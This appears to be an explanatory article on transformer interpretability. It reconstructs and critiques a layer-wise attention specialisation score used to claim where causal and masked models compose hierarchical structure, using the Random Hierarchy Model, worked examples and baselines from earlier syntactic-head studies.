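# Layer-wise specialisation scores and what they show about compositional computation in transformers

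## Background: transformer layers and sequences with a known hierarchy

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or arbitrary symbols) and produces predictions about it. It is a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. Today's large language models are transformers, and they are useful partly because they can handle combinations that never occurred in their training data. When a transformer gets a new combination of known parts right, can we tell which layers combined them?

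A layer-wise specialisation score is a proposed measure of how much each layer's attention varies with tokens' positions in a hierarchical structure. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, used such a score to argue that models reading left to right compose in their first layer and models reading in both directions compose in their last. Judging that claim requires a rough understanding of what a layer does, and data whose hierarchy is known exactly. Ordinary language is a poor source of such data because it can be ambiguous. For example, "I saw him with the binoculars", from Parley (2026), *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, has two valid trees, and the sentence alone doesn't determine which is right. Liu instead used sequences from an artificial grammar, the Random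 Hierarchy Model.

### What a layer does

A token enters the network as a vector (512 numbers long in Liu's models), and the network keeps one vector for every position from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so whatever layer 0 added at position 4 is still there at layer 5 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

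Two components produce the update. Attention first carries information between positions, and the feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Parley follows the usual convention of counting the pair as one layer. Layers are numbered from 0, so a six-layer model has layers 0 to 5.

Attention deserves a formula, because the specialisation score depends on it. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$ for every position $i$. The weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$ is

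$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. For each $i$ the weights are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a third vector at each position, the value, and delivers to position $i$ the average of all the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$. The matrix of weights is the attention pattern. A layer runs several heads side by side (four in Liu's models), each with its own pattern. Note how little the pattern contains: it records where a position reads from, while the values determine what arrives there and the feed-forward network does further work on it.

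A causal model sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ comes later than $i$, and it learns by predicting the next token. A masked model has no such restriction, and it learns by filling in tokens that have been replaced with a special symbol, using the context on both sides. If tokens 1 to 4 form a unit, a causal model cannot summarise the whole unit before position 4, whereas a masked model can do so at any position. The two kinds of model in Liu's experiments also differed in their training tasks, because the masked ones were also trained to predict the symbol at the root of the tree. A difference between their results could therefore come from the extra task as much as from whether the model can attend to later tokens.

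### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) to find out how much data deep networks need for hierarchical tasks. It is a family of grammars. Each grammar starts from one root symbol and replaces symbols by strings of other symbols, generation after generation, until only visible tokens remain. The symbols above the tokens are hidden: they generate blocks of tokens and never appear in the sequence. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, set out the constraints:

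- The tree never changes. Every symbol expands into exactly $s$ symbols, and this happens $L$ times, so every sequence has $s^L$ tokens.
- Each level of the tree has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols.
- Each hidden symbol has $m$ rules, that is, $m$ alternative expansions, all equally probable.
- No two hidden symbols share an expansion. The rules at one level use up $mv$ different strings out of the $v^s$ that exist, hence $mv\le v^s$.

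A random draw within these limits fixes the rules once, and they then apply to every sequence. The last constraint lets anyone who has the rules work backwards from the tokens to the entire tree. It also preserves structure in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that if random rules could overlap freely, the tokens would be nearly independent of one another.

As an example, consider a small grammar with $s=2$, $L=3$, $v=3$ and $m=2$. Levels are numbered upwards from the tokens (level 0) to the root (level 3), so that a symbol's level is also its height in the tree. Some papers on the RHM number them downwards instead.

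| Symbols | Rules |
|---|---|
| Level 3 (root) | A → DE or FD; B → EE or DF; C → ED or FF |
| Level 2 | D → GH or II; E → HG or GI; F → HH or IG |
| Level 1 | G → xy or zx; H → yy or xz; I → zz or yx |

Each row uses six of the nine possible pairs, and no pair occurs twice in a row. Now derive a sequence. Draw the root at random from A, B and C; say it is B. B has two rules; say the draw gives DF. Then D becomes GH and F becomes IG, which makes the level-1 string GHIG. Finally the first G becomes xy, H becomes xz, I becomes yx, and the last G becomes zx:

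```
level 3                   B
level 2           D               F
level 1       G       H       I       G
level 0     x   y   x   z   y   x   z   x
position    1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

The symbol G occurs twice, expanded once as xy and once as zx. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues call such interchangeable expansions synonyms, and much of what follows depends on whether a network treats them as the same thing.

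Deriving the sequence took one choice of root and seven choices of rule, so its probability is $\tfrac13\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^7=1/384$. The grammar generates 384 of the $3^8=6561$ possible eight-token strings. In general, the number of sequences a grammar generates is $v\,m^{(s^L-1)/(s-1)}$. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses a grammar with $s=2$, $L=5$, $v=32$ and $m=8$, which generates $2^{98}$ sequences, compared with a training set of $2^{28}$, so a model that predicts well on such data cannot have stored the sequences.

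The fixed tree is the least language-like feature of the model. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) defines a variant in which a symbol may expand into two or three symbols, so sentence length varies between $2^L$ and $3^L$ and the tree is no longer known in advance. With $L=3$, there are 1,872 possible tree shapes by Parley's count. The original RHM has only one, so the positions of two tokens determine how they are related. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it also makes it hard to distinguish an attention pattern that follows the tree from one that follows position.

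### Why nearby branches correlate more strongly

The tree relation between two tokens is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the lowest symbol from which both descend. In the eight-token tree, positions 1 and 2 meet at height 1, and positions 1 and 4 meet at height 2. Positions 4 and 5 are adjacent in the sequence but meet only at the root, so they are as far apart in the tree as two tokens can be.

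Two tokens with a low common ancestor constrain each other strongly, because few random choices separate them. In the example grammar one can work this out exactly. Every token is equally frequent at every position, so if two positions were independent, each combination of two tokens would have probability $1/9\approx 0.111$. The actual probabilities deviate from that by less and less as the common ancestor moves up:

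| Height of common ancestor | Number of position pairs | Example | Probability of a token combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 1/6 or 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 and 4 | 1/8 or 1/12 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 and 5 | 11/96 (0.115) or 5/48 (0.104) |

The deviation shrinks by a factor of four with each level in this small and unusually symmetrical grammar. For large random grammars, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, derived a typical correlation of

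$$\tilde C^{(\ell)}\simeq\sqrt{\frac{1-m/v^{s-1}}{v^3\,m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

between tokens whose common ancestor has height $\ell$, which is a drop by a factor of $m$ per level. They also give a way to see where the exponent comes from. To produce two tokens that meet at height $\ell$, the grammar makes one of $v$ choices for the ancestor, one of $m$ choices for its rule, and then, at each of the remaining $\ell-1$ generations, $m$ choices on either branch. That is $vm^{2\ell-1}$ possibilities, and the number of training sequences needed to detect the correlation grows in the same proportion. With $v=32$ and $m=8$ the three values are 256, 16,384 and about a million. A network learning from finite data will therefore pick up the bottom of the tree long before the top.

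The numerator is zero when $m=v^{s-1}$. In the example, that would mean three rules per symbol, so all nine pairs would occur at every level. All 6561 strings would then be equally probable, and their distribution would contain no information about the tree.

Correlations also make the hidden symbols learnable from tokens alone. Since xy and zx both come from G, they have exactly the same statistical relation to everything outside the pair. A learner that never observes G can still learn from the data to group xy and zx, and Cagnetta and colleagues base their theory of learning on this.

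### Belief propagation as a yardstick

Because the tree stays fixed, an efficient algorithm called belief propagation can compute the exact probability of any missing token, given the rules. It passes messages along the branches, first up from the known tokens and then down to the unknown one. Each message is a list of $v$ probabilities, one for each symbol that could stand at that node. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) note in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Where tree shapes vary, the inside-outside algorithm computes these probabilities instead. It is more general but needs more computation.

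Suppose we know the first seven tokens of the example, x y x z y x z, and want to predict the eighth. The messages run as follows.

1. Upwards, the pairs xy, xz and yx yield G, H and I.
2. G and H together yield D, so the left half of the tree is settled.
3. Downwards: only A → DE and B → DF have D on the left, so the right half must be E or F.
4. The right half begins with I. F has an expansion that begins with I, namely IG, and E has none. So the last level-1 symbol is G.
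5. G has one expansion that begins with z, which is zx. The eighth token is x, with certainty.

A predictor that used only token 7 would give x and z even odds, since both can follow z. Adding tokens 5 and 6 doesn't help in this instance, because IG and II are both valid pairs. The information that determines the answer comes from the other half of the sequence, through the root.

Averaged over all sequences of this grammar, the best attainable accuracy on the eighth token is 1/3 with no context, 1/2 with token 7, 3/4 with tokens 5 to 7, and 7/8 with all seven preceding tokens. Accuracy is hard to interpret without these reference values, which come from exact inference. A model stuck at 75 per cent has matched the best accuracy attainable from tokens 5 to 7 but has made no use of the root. A model at 87.5 per cent has reached the ceiling, and its remaining errors are due to randomness in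 the grammar.

Experiments support comparing transformers with ideal predictors. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on 16-token sequences and found that the loss fell in steps. Each plateau matched the loss of an ideal predictor with access to a subtree one level taller than at the previous plateau. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the full probability distributions of their masked transformers with the exact ones, using a close relative of the RHM in which the rules have unequal probabilities. The distributions nearly matched on sequences from the grammar. Agreement was looser but still strong on uniformly random strings, which are very unlike the training data. This suggests that the networks had learned how likely each token is, not only which is most likely.

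Agreement with belief propagation concerns only the output, so it doesn't show what each layer computes. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count $2L-1$ successive steps for the up-and-down procedure, which for $L=3$ are the five above. They also describe a shortcut for fixed trees that combines the downward pass into one final update and needs $L+1$ steps. Garnier-Brun and colleagues sketch a transformer that completes the computation in $L$ layers by storing more at each position. So no single schedule determines which symbol a network must have computed by which layer.

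### Composition, abstraction and pattern matching

Liu's interpretation depends on a contrast between hierarchical reasoning and pattern matching. Both terms are loose in ordinary use, but with the example grammar we can define them precisely enough for an experiment to disprove claims about them.

Compositional computation means solving parts of a problem and using the results as inputs to later steps. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) gives the simplest case as $f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),x_3)$, where $f_1$ reduces two inputs to one intermediate result and $f_2$ needs only that result and the third input. In the eight-token example, D is such an intermediate result. If a network uses D, then overwriting it with E inside the network, without changing the tokens, should change the prediction in a predictable way. With E on the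 left, the right half must be E or D. Only D has an expansion that starts with I, namely II, so the predicted eighth token should change from x to z. If the network had predicted x without using D, the overwrite would not be expected to produce z.

Hierarchical abstraction means representing a block by its hidden symbol, so that blocks with the same symbol are treated alike. Swapping one block for another tests this. If xy at the start of the sequence is replaced by its synonym zx, both tokens change, but the block still stands for G, so the prediction for token 8 should not change. If xy is replaced by yy, only one token changes, but the block now stands for H, the left half becomes F, and the eighth token is x or z with equal probability. (The original ending is still grammatical, but the root is now C.) A representation that changes with the second swap but not the first is tracking the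 hidden symbol. If it only registered how many tokens differ, it would change more with the first. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues based a measure of internal representations on swaps like these.

Abstraction and composition can each occur without the other. A layer might represent G well while nothing later uses that representation, which would be abstraction without composition. A model can also compose through intermediate results that don't correspond to the grammar's symbols.

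Pattern matching, in the narrow sense Liu's contrast requires, means predicting from stored token sequences or positional regularities without computing the hidden symbols. The purest example would be a table of every seven-token beginning and its continuation. Such a table is feasible for 384 sequences and would reach the full 87.5 per cent. However, it would fail on any beginning it had not stored, even if every part of that beginning appeared in stored ones.

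Chang and colleagues define pattern matching more broadly. They call two fragments functionally equivalent if exchanging them leaves the output the same in every context where the training data permit the comparison, provided there are at least $k$ such contexts. The coverage of the data is the set of inputs that can be reached from the training inputs by repeated exchanges of this kind, and generalisation inside the coverage counts as pattern matching. A network that names the root from all eight tokens, and has learned from examples to treat xy and zx as equivalent, would be a pattern matcher by this definition and would also show hierarchical abstraction by the definition above. The narrow sense of pattern matching distinguishes the two, so it is better suited to assessing whether a layer does hierarchical reasoning "rather than pattern matching".

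A network trained on sequences generated by a grammar does not necessarily use that grammar to process them. Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier studies in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, and transformers did not consistently favour the hierarchical one.

### Liu's four test conditions

Liu measured the specialisation score under four conditions, which differ in how the test sequences relate to the training data. The model could receive complete example sequences as context before each test sequence.

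The **memorisation** (mem) test uses sequences from the training set. The **in-distribution** (ind) test uses sequences drawn in the same way but held back from training. In the example grammar, one might train on 300 of the 384 sequences and keep the other 84 for the in-distribution test.

**Gen-same** uses new combinations of known rules. The in-distribution sequences are also new, so the difference must be that the training data systematically leave out the combinations in Gen-same. For example, one could remove every sequence that uses both B → DF and D → GH. This would remove 32 of the 384 sequences, including the one derived above, but each rule would still appear in other sequences. Liu does not specify which combinations the training data omitted, and the difficulty of the test depends on that choice.

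**Transfer** changes frequencies. In the standard RHM all $m$ rules of a symbol are equally probable. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied a version in which the rules at one chosen level follow a Zipf law, the kind of skewed distribution that word frequencies show: the $k$-th rule has probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. With two rules and $a=1$ the split is 80 to 20. Liu's transfer sequences use the known rules but have the skew at a different level from the training data. A model might train on data in which G becomes xy four times out of five, and then face data in which xy and zx are equally common while B becomes EE four times out of five. (Liu's description is not quite consistent. The methods section calls the rules uniform, while the introduction assigns a Zipf law to designated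 levels, and only the latter gives the transfer condition anything to change.)

Transfer demands less than it can seem to, because moving the skew changes only the probabilities of the sequences. The rules stay the same, and all 384 sequences remain possible. Some of the test sequences may have occurred in training, unless the experimenter excluded them. The example sequences in the context could also give the model a sample of the new frequencies.

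Liu's name for this condition, "cross-layer transfer", could cause a more serious misunderstanding, because "layer" here means a level of the tree. It has the same meaning in Liu's phrase "Zipf-distributed layers", and Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart likewise use "layer" for a generation of the grammar. Nothing moves from one layer of the network to another in this condition, and a high score is no evidence that anything did. The two meanings are even easier to confuse because Liu uses $L$ for both the depth of the grammar and the number of layers in the transformer.

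## How a specialisation score is computed from attention

Liu defines a layer's specialisation as the variance in its attention patterns across the hierarchical relations between tokens. The score should be high if the layer gives very different weights to siblings, cousins and tokens on the far side of the tree, and low if it gives them all the same weight, since its attention then doesn't depend on the tree.

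The preprint doesn't include a formula, and several would fit Liu's description. On the eight-token tree, two reasonable readings give scores for the same head that differ by a factor of sixteen. The formula below is a reconstruction from that description.

### A reconstruction

Take one head and run the model on a set $X$ of sequences. Sort all ordered pairs of different positions by tree relation, and let $P_r$ be the set of pairs whose lowest common ancestor has height $r$. The mean weight the head gives to pairs of that kind is

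$$\bar\alpha_r=\frac{1}{|X|\,|P_r|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in P_r}\alpha_{ij}(x).$$

A grammar with $L$ levels of rules yields $L$ such means. The head's score is their variance:

$$V=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\Big(\bar\alpha_r-\frac1L\sum_{r'=1}^{L}\bar\alpha_{r'}\Big)^2.$$

Averaging $V$ over the heads of layer $n$ gives a raw layer score $S_n$. Dividing $S_n$ by the sum of the raw scores over all layers gives a normalised score, $S_n/\sum_{n'}S_{n'}$.

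The formula leaves out the weight that each position gives to itself and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Otherwise "self" would be a fourth relation on the eight-token tree, and a head in which every token attends only to itself would score 3/16, close to the maximum, although it moves no information between positions. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) also drops distance zero from its attention statistics, because the self-attention peak there would dominate them.

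### Four heads on the eight-token tree

In the eight-token tree, every token has one sibling (height 1), two relatives at height 2 and four at height 3, in the other half of the sequence. If a head in a bidirectional model attends only to the sibling, its mean attention at heights 1, 2 and 3 is 1, 0 and 0. The average of these means is 1/3, the deviations are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and the variance is 2/9. The "totals" in the last two columns add up the attention each group receives instead of averaging it over pairs.

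| What the head reads | Mean weight at heights 1, 2, 3 | Variance of means | Total weight at heights 1, 2, 3 | Variance of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven other tokens evenly | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 0 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 2/63 (0.032) |
| Only the sibling | 1, 0, 0 | 2/9 (0.222) | 1, 0, 0 | 2/9 (0.222) |
| Its four-token block evenly | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/81 (0.025) | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/27 (0.074) |
| Only the far half, evenly | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/72 (0.014) | 0, 0, 1 | 2/9 (0.222) |

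The heads in the second and fourth rows are both as selective as they can be about the tree, since each reads from only one of the three relations. When the score uses means, the far-half head still scores sixteen times lower, because it divides one unit of attention among four tokens and the variance squares the difference. In general, a head that reads evenly from only the tokens at height $r$ gives each of them a weight of $1/((s-1)s^{r-1})$, so its score falls by a factor of $s^2$ with every level. With five levels and two branches per symbol, a head that reads across the root scores 256 times lower than a head that reads from siblings.

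This makes the score an awkward measure of compositional computation. In the earlier prediction example, the information that determined the eighth token came from the other half of the sequence, through the root. A head that attended directly to that half would look almost unspecialised, while a head that only paired neighbouring tokens would get the highest score.

Using totals instead of means removes the penalty, so the far-half head also scores 2/9. But uniform attention no longer scores zero, because there are four times as many tokens at height 3 as at height 1. Subtracting the share expected under uniform attention from each total makes uniform attention score zero again, and gives the sibling head 8/21 and the far-half head 2/21. This gap is fourfold, compared with sixteenfold for the variance of the means. Keeping the means but replacing their variance with their mean absolute deviation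 also gives a fourfold gap (4/9 against 1/9).

None of these numbers shows which relation gets the attention. When computed from totals, the score is the same for the sibling head and the far-half head, even though one attends to the nearest position in the tree and the other to the most distant ones. Reports of such a score should therefore include the group means or totals.

### What a causal mask does to the score

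In a causal model, the same formula gives uniform attention a score of about 0.009 rather than zero. Position 2 can read only from its sibling, which gets a weight of 1, while position 8 can read from seven earlier tokens, which get 1/7 each. Early positions therefore give larger weights, and most of the few pairs they can form are close relatives, so the mean weight is highest for siblings (0.42) and lowest for tokens in different halves (0.19). This uniform head scores nearly two thirds as much as the bidirectional head that reads only from the far half, so raw scores from causal and masked models are not on the same scale.

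A head that always attends to the previous token is more troubling. Positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 attend to their siblings, positions 3 and 7 attend to a token related at height 2, and position 5 attends across the root. The group means are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and the score is 0.164. The highest score any causal head can reach on this tree is 0.170, because odd positions cannot attend to their siblings and must attend elsewhere. A head that uses only distance therefore gets 96 per cent of the maximum score.

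### Attention that falls outside the tree

Real attention heads put much of their weight on positions unrelated to any tree. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, directs 57 per cent of its attention on average to the first token of the sentence, and that some heads direct over 97 per cent there. They took this to be a default for when nothing else in the sentence is relevant to a head, and excluded it. The masked model BERT similarly directs much of its attention to the marker that separates passages of text. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) showed that from about the fifth layer on, changing the attention to that marker hardly changes the model's output.

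Anyone who excludes such weight must also decide whether to rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. For example, a head might give 90 per cent of its attention to a default token and 10 per cent to the sibling. Without rescaling, its score is a hundred times lower than the sibling head's. With rescaling, the two heads tie. Leaving the weights as they are can hide a selective head, while rescaling them can inflate the score of a head that does almost nothing.

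Vig and Belinkov ran into this problem when they considered using variance to measure how much a head's attention changes from one input to the next. (Liu's score measures something different, because it compares tree relations.) After they removed attention to the first token, most of the remaining weights were close to zero, and many heads that clearly responded to content had very low variance. They chose the mean absolute deviation instead.

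A similar difficulty arises in Liu's set-up, where most of the models trained with 32 example sequences in the context, because tokens in different sequences have no common ancestor. If the examples and the test sequence each have eight tokens, a bidirectional head that attends evenly gives the test sequence only about 3 per cent of its attention. A formula can discard the attention to the examples, rescale the attention within the test sequence, or treat "another sequence" as a separate relation, and these options can rank layers differently.

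### Averaging over sequences and heads

The reconstruction averages weights over all sequences and then takes the variance. Computing a variance for each sequence and then averaging the variances would give a different result. The order doesn't matter for simpler scores that use only averages over equally long sequences. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores heads for attending to the current token by averaging the diagonal of the attention pattern in each of 128 sequences and then averaging the results.

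A bidirectional head whose attention depends on the tokens' content might attend to the sibling in one seventh of the sequences, the two tokens at height 2 in two sevenths, and the far half in the rest. Averaging the attention weights over sequences first gives every relation a mean weight of 1/7, so the score is 0. Computing the variance in each sequence and then averaging gives 1/18. The first method measures a fixed preference for certain tree relations, while the second measures how selective the head is in each sequence, whether or not its choices have anything to do with the tree.

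A layer's score also depends on how its heads are combined. Suppose one of a layer's four heads reads only from siblings and the other three attend evenly. Taking the highest head score gives the layer 2/9, and averaging the four scores gives 1/18. Averaging the four attention patterns before computing a score gives 1/72. The layer would also score 1/72 if all four heads read only from the far half.

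An unweighted average over heads can easily hide specialised heads, such as those Clark and colleagues found in BERT. They measured how often the word a head attends to most from a given word is that word's grammatical parent. The best single head was correct for 34.5 per cent of words over all relations, but one head picked out the verb for 86.8 per cent of direct objects and another picked out the noun for 94.3 per cent of determiners (words such as "the"). A small classifier trained to combine all the heads, using word vectors to help weight them, identified 77 per cent of parents.

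### Turning scores into shares

Dividing each layer's score by the sum over layers makes models with very different raw scores comparable. But the shares must add up to one, so when one layer's share rises, the combined share of the others falls. For example, raw scores of 0.02 and 0.06 in a two-layer model give shares of 25 and 75 per cent. If layer 0's raw score rises to 0.06 and layer 1's stays the same, both shares become 50 per cent, and layer 1 appears to have lost a third of its specialisation. Shares also don't show the overall size of the effect, so a model whose layers all score close to zero can have the same shares as one with strongly selective heads.

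Liu's published scores are not plain variances. The highest score Liu gives for layer 0 of the causal model is 0.51, but numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, or above 1/2 under the other common convention, which divides by one less than the number of groups. Liu must therefore have rescaled the variance or added it up over heads or relations. Liu probably did not normalise the scores into shares across layers, because the causal model's average specialisation is described as falling late in training. If that is an average over layers, the scores cannot be shares, since the shares of six layers always average one sixth. The scale of Liu's scores is therefore unknown, so one can compare them with one another but not with values from a different formula.

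### Baselines

A score of 0.05 is hard to interpret without the score of a model that has learned nothing about the tree. The most basic comparison is with an untrained copy of the same network. Causal attention creates positional structure before any training, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports for the vectors a model computes rather than for its attention weights. In a randomly initialised model, a score for the similarity of neighbouring positions was 0.39 for the token embeddings and at least 0.84 after every layer. The score of 0.009 for uniform causal attention arises in a similar way, and an untrained causal model would start close to it because its attention is nearly even.

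Random weights can also be used to test whether a threshold is strict enough. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used weight matrices to label 250 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL as implementing some relation between tokens. Only 5 random matrices with matching mean and spread received a label.

A second control keeps the attention patterns and shuffles the tree. There are 315 ways to attach eight positions to this binary tree, few enough to try them all. The bidirectional sibling head reaches 2/9 on only 3 of them, including the true one, so its score is unlikely to be an accident. But the causal previous-token head also scores as high as it does on the true tree on only two of the other 314. Siblings are neighbours in the true tree, so a head that attends to the previous token can score well without using the tree, and shuffling usually separates those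 siblings. This control can therefore show that attention lines up with the tree, but not that the tree causes the attention pattern.

The score therefore needs a positional baseline, which subtracts the average attention weight at each distance. This reduces the previous-token head's score to zero. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a similar correction to study heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. It subtracts each head's attention to the previous word and corrects for the large number of heads and training checkpoints tested. In the larger of its two models, 11 heads still stood out. A baseline based on distance is incomplete for the Random Hierarchy Model, because the fixed tree lets a head find every sibling from absolute position alone, by attending forward from odd positions and back from even ones. Using the variant with varying tree shapes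 would rule this out.

Finally, the measurement must be repeated across training runs and grammars. Testing on thousands of sequences gives a very precise score for one trained network, but only several training runs can show whether another random initialisation would put the highest score in the same layer. Several grammars are necessary because their rules are drawn at random, and some draws produce stronger correlations at a given level than others. The amount of training data should also stay the same across comparisons. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds each. Heads that track grammatical relations emerged sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and models trained on too little data never developed them.

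### Earlier measures of syntactic heads

Scores like these date back to 2019, when several groups compared attention in language models with sentences annotated for grammatical dependencies. A dependency links a word to its grammatical parent, such as a subject to its verb.

Vig and Belinkov came closest to Liu's score. They computed the share of attention that connects words in a dependency relation,

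$$\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathrm{dep}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_x\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}(x)},$$

where dep is 1 for related words and 0 for all others. This resembles the version of the reconstruction that uses totals, with two groups instead of three. They reported it by layer, next to the share of word pairs that are related at all, and found that it peaked in the middle layers of GPT-2. The single best head had an alignment of 0.42. It was also the head whose attention varied least with the input, because it simply attended to the previous word, and adjacent words in that corpus have a 42 per cent chance of being related. So the example of the previous-token head on the eight-token tree has a counterpart in a real model.

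Most other work from that year scored heads one at a time, by the word they attend to most. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and tied specialisation to usefulness: when they pruned heads, the specialised ones were the last to go, and removing 38 of 48 encoder heads cost very little translation quality. Their criterion required a head to beat the best guess from relative position. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added an untrained network to that comparison. For each relation, their figures give the accuracy of the best head:

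| Relation | Trained BERT | Most common offset | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Object and verb | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |

The third row shows why one control isn't enough. The adjective result looks as strong as the object result when compared with the untrained network, but most of it disappears under the position control.

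Catteau and colleagues still use a measure of this kind. They take the best combination of head, layer and direction of attention, and report the fraction of words whose most-attended word is the correct parent. All of these measures identify the relation that a head tracks, and most of them identify the head. A variance over tree relations, averaged over a layer, identifies neither the relation nor the head, but it covers every level of the tree in one number. On artificial grammars, the trees are also exact rather than produced by an annotator or a parser.

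"Specialisation" can also refer to how much heads differ from each other, rather than to how they relate to an external structure. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) measures it as the cosine similarity between two heads. Catteau and colleagues solved a simplified attention model mathematically and found that, in a regime with little data and weak regularisation, the heads become different only because each fits accidents of the training sample. They conclude that distinct attention patterns don't by themselves imply specialisation that improves generalisation.

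A head that passes the positional test may have little effect on the output. Four heads in GPT-2 small meet Voita and colleagues' criterion for subjects and verbs. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend to the wrong noun, but on average the model's predictions still fitted the true subject better.

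## What the score showed in six-layer transformers

Liu claims that causal models compose in their first layer and masked models in their last. The evidence comes from transformers with six layers, four heads per layer and vectors of width 512.

### Missing details of the experiment

The preprint doesn't give the vocabulary size $v$ or the number of rules per symbol $m$, so it is hard to know how difficult the task was. In their study of Zipf-distributed rules, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning to name the root takes around $vm^L$ training sequences when all rules are equally probable. For the eight-token tree, that is 24 of the 384 possible sequences with $v=3$ and $m=2$, and 16,384 of about 67 million with $v=32$ and $m=8$. A six-layer transformer could store the whole of the smaller grammar but not the larger one.

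The number of rules also affects how much a model can learn about the rare ones. When the skew is at the bottom level, learning the $k$-th most common rule requires $vm^{L-1}/f_k$ sequences according to the theory, where $f_k$ is the rule's probability. With eight rules per symbol and probabilities proportional to $1/k^2$, the rarest rule occurs about 1 per cent of the time and takes 64 times as much data to learn as the most common one. A model could therefore reach the transfer test without having learned all the "known" rules.

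Liu also doesn't say how many random seeds the scores come from, so readers can't compare the differences between layers with those between training runs.

The text contains no accuracy figures either. Liu reports that performance improved with task complexity and with the number of example sequences in the context, and that the out-of-distribution tests needed substantially more examples than the in-distribution ones. The benefit from examples is puzzling. If one fixed grammar generates every sequence independently, a model that already knows the rules and their frequencies can learn nothing from the examples about the next in-distribution sequence. The examples may have helped because the model hadn't finished learning the rules or because something varied from one context to the next, but Liu's description doesn't show which.

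He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained GPT-style transformers on functions of the form $z=ax+by \bmod p$. The model never sees $a$ and $b$, so it has to work them out from the solved examples in its context. Liu's appendix matches that paper's account of architecture, initialisation and training almost word for word, including a remark about lowering the learning rate for "larger p values". In that paper, $p$ is the modulus, 29 by default, but the Random Hierarchy Model has no such parameter. Liu's appendix also mentions depths of two, four and six layers, and it describes only GPT-like models, although half of Liu's comparison concerns masked ones.

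It is therefore doubtful that the appendix describes Liu's own runs. This matters most for the length of training, because the appendix gives 200,000 steps but Liu's account of the training phases stops at 35,000. The figure of 32 example sequences per context also comes from the appendix, so the same doubt applies to it.

### Scores by layer

Liu's argument depends mainly on three layers and two of the four test conditions, gen-same and transfer. Gen-same uses new combinations of known rules, and transfer moves the skewed frequencies to another level of the grammar.

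| Model and layer | Gen-same | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, layer 0 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Causal, layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Masked, layer 5 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Liu attributes the contrast between the models to which tokens each can attend to. A causal model predicts from earlier tokens alone, so on this account it must extract the hierarchy immediately, which forces composition into the first layer. A masked model can gather information from the whole sequence first and assemble the structure in its last layer.

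Layer 0's score more than doubled when the frequencies in the data changed from those in training. Liu calls this rise a "hallmark of genuine hierarchical reasoning" and concludes from it that the layer learned abstract principles of composition rather than surface patterns. If the layer had only picked up the training frequencies, one might expect its attention to become less organised when they changed.

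Since both models reach 0.51 on transfer, Liu concludes that compositional reasoning depends on a model specialising somewhere, and that the location can vary with the architecture.

The numbers in the table don't fit this hypothesis well, although it is reasonable and opposite patterns in two networks of the same size would be worth explaining.

On gen-same, the condition closest to the usual meaning of compositional generalisation, layer 1 of the causal model scores twice as high as layer 0. If a high score marks where a model composes, then the causal model composes in layer 1 on this test. Layer 1 is arguably still early, but Liu's claim is specifically about layer 0.

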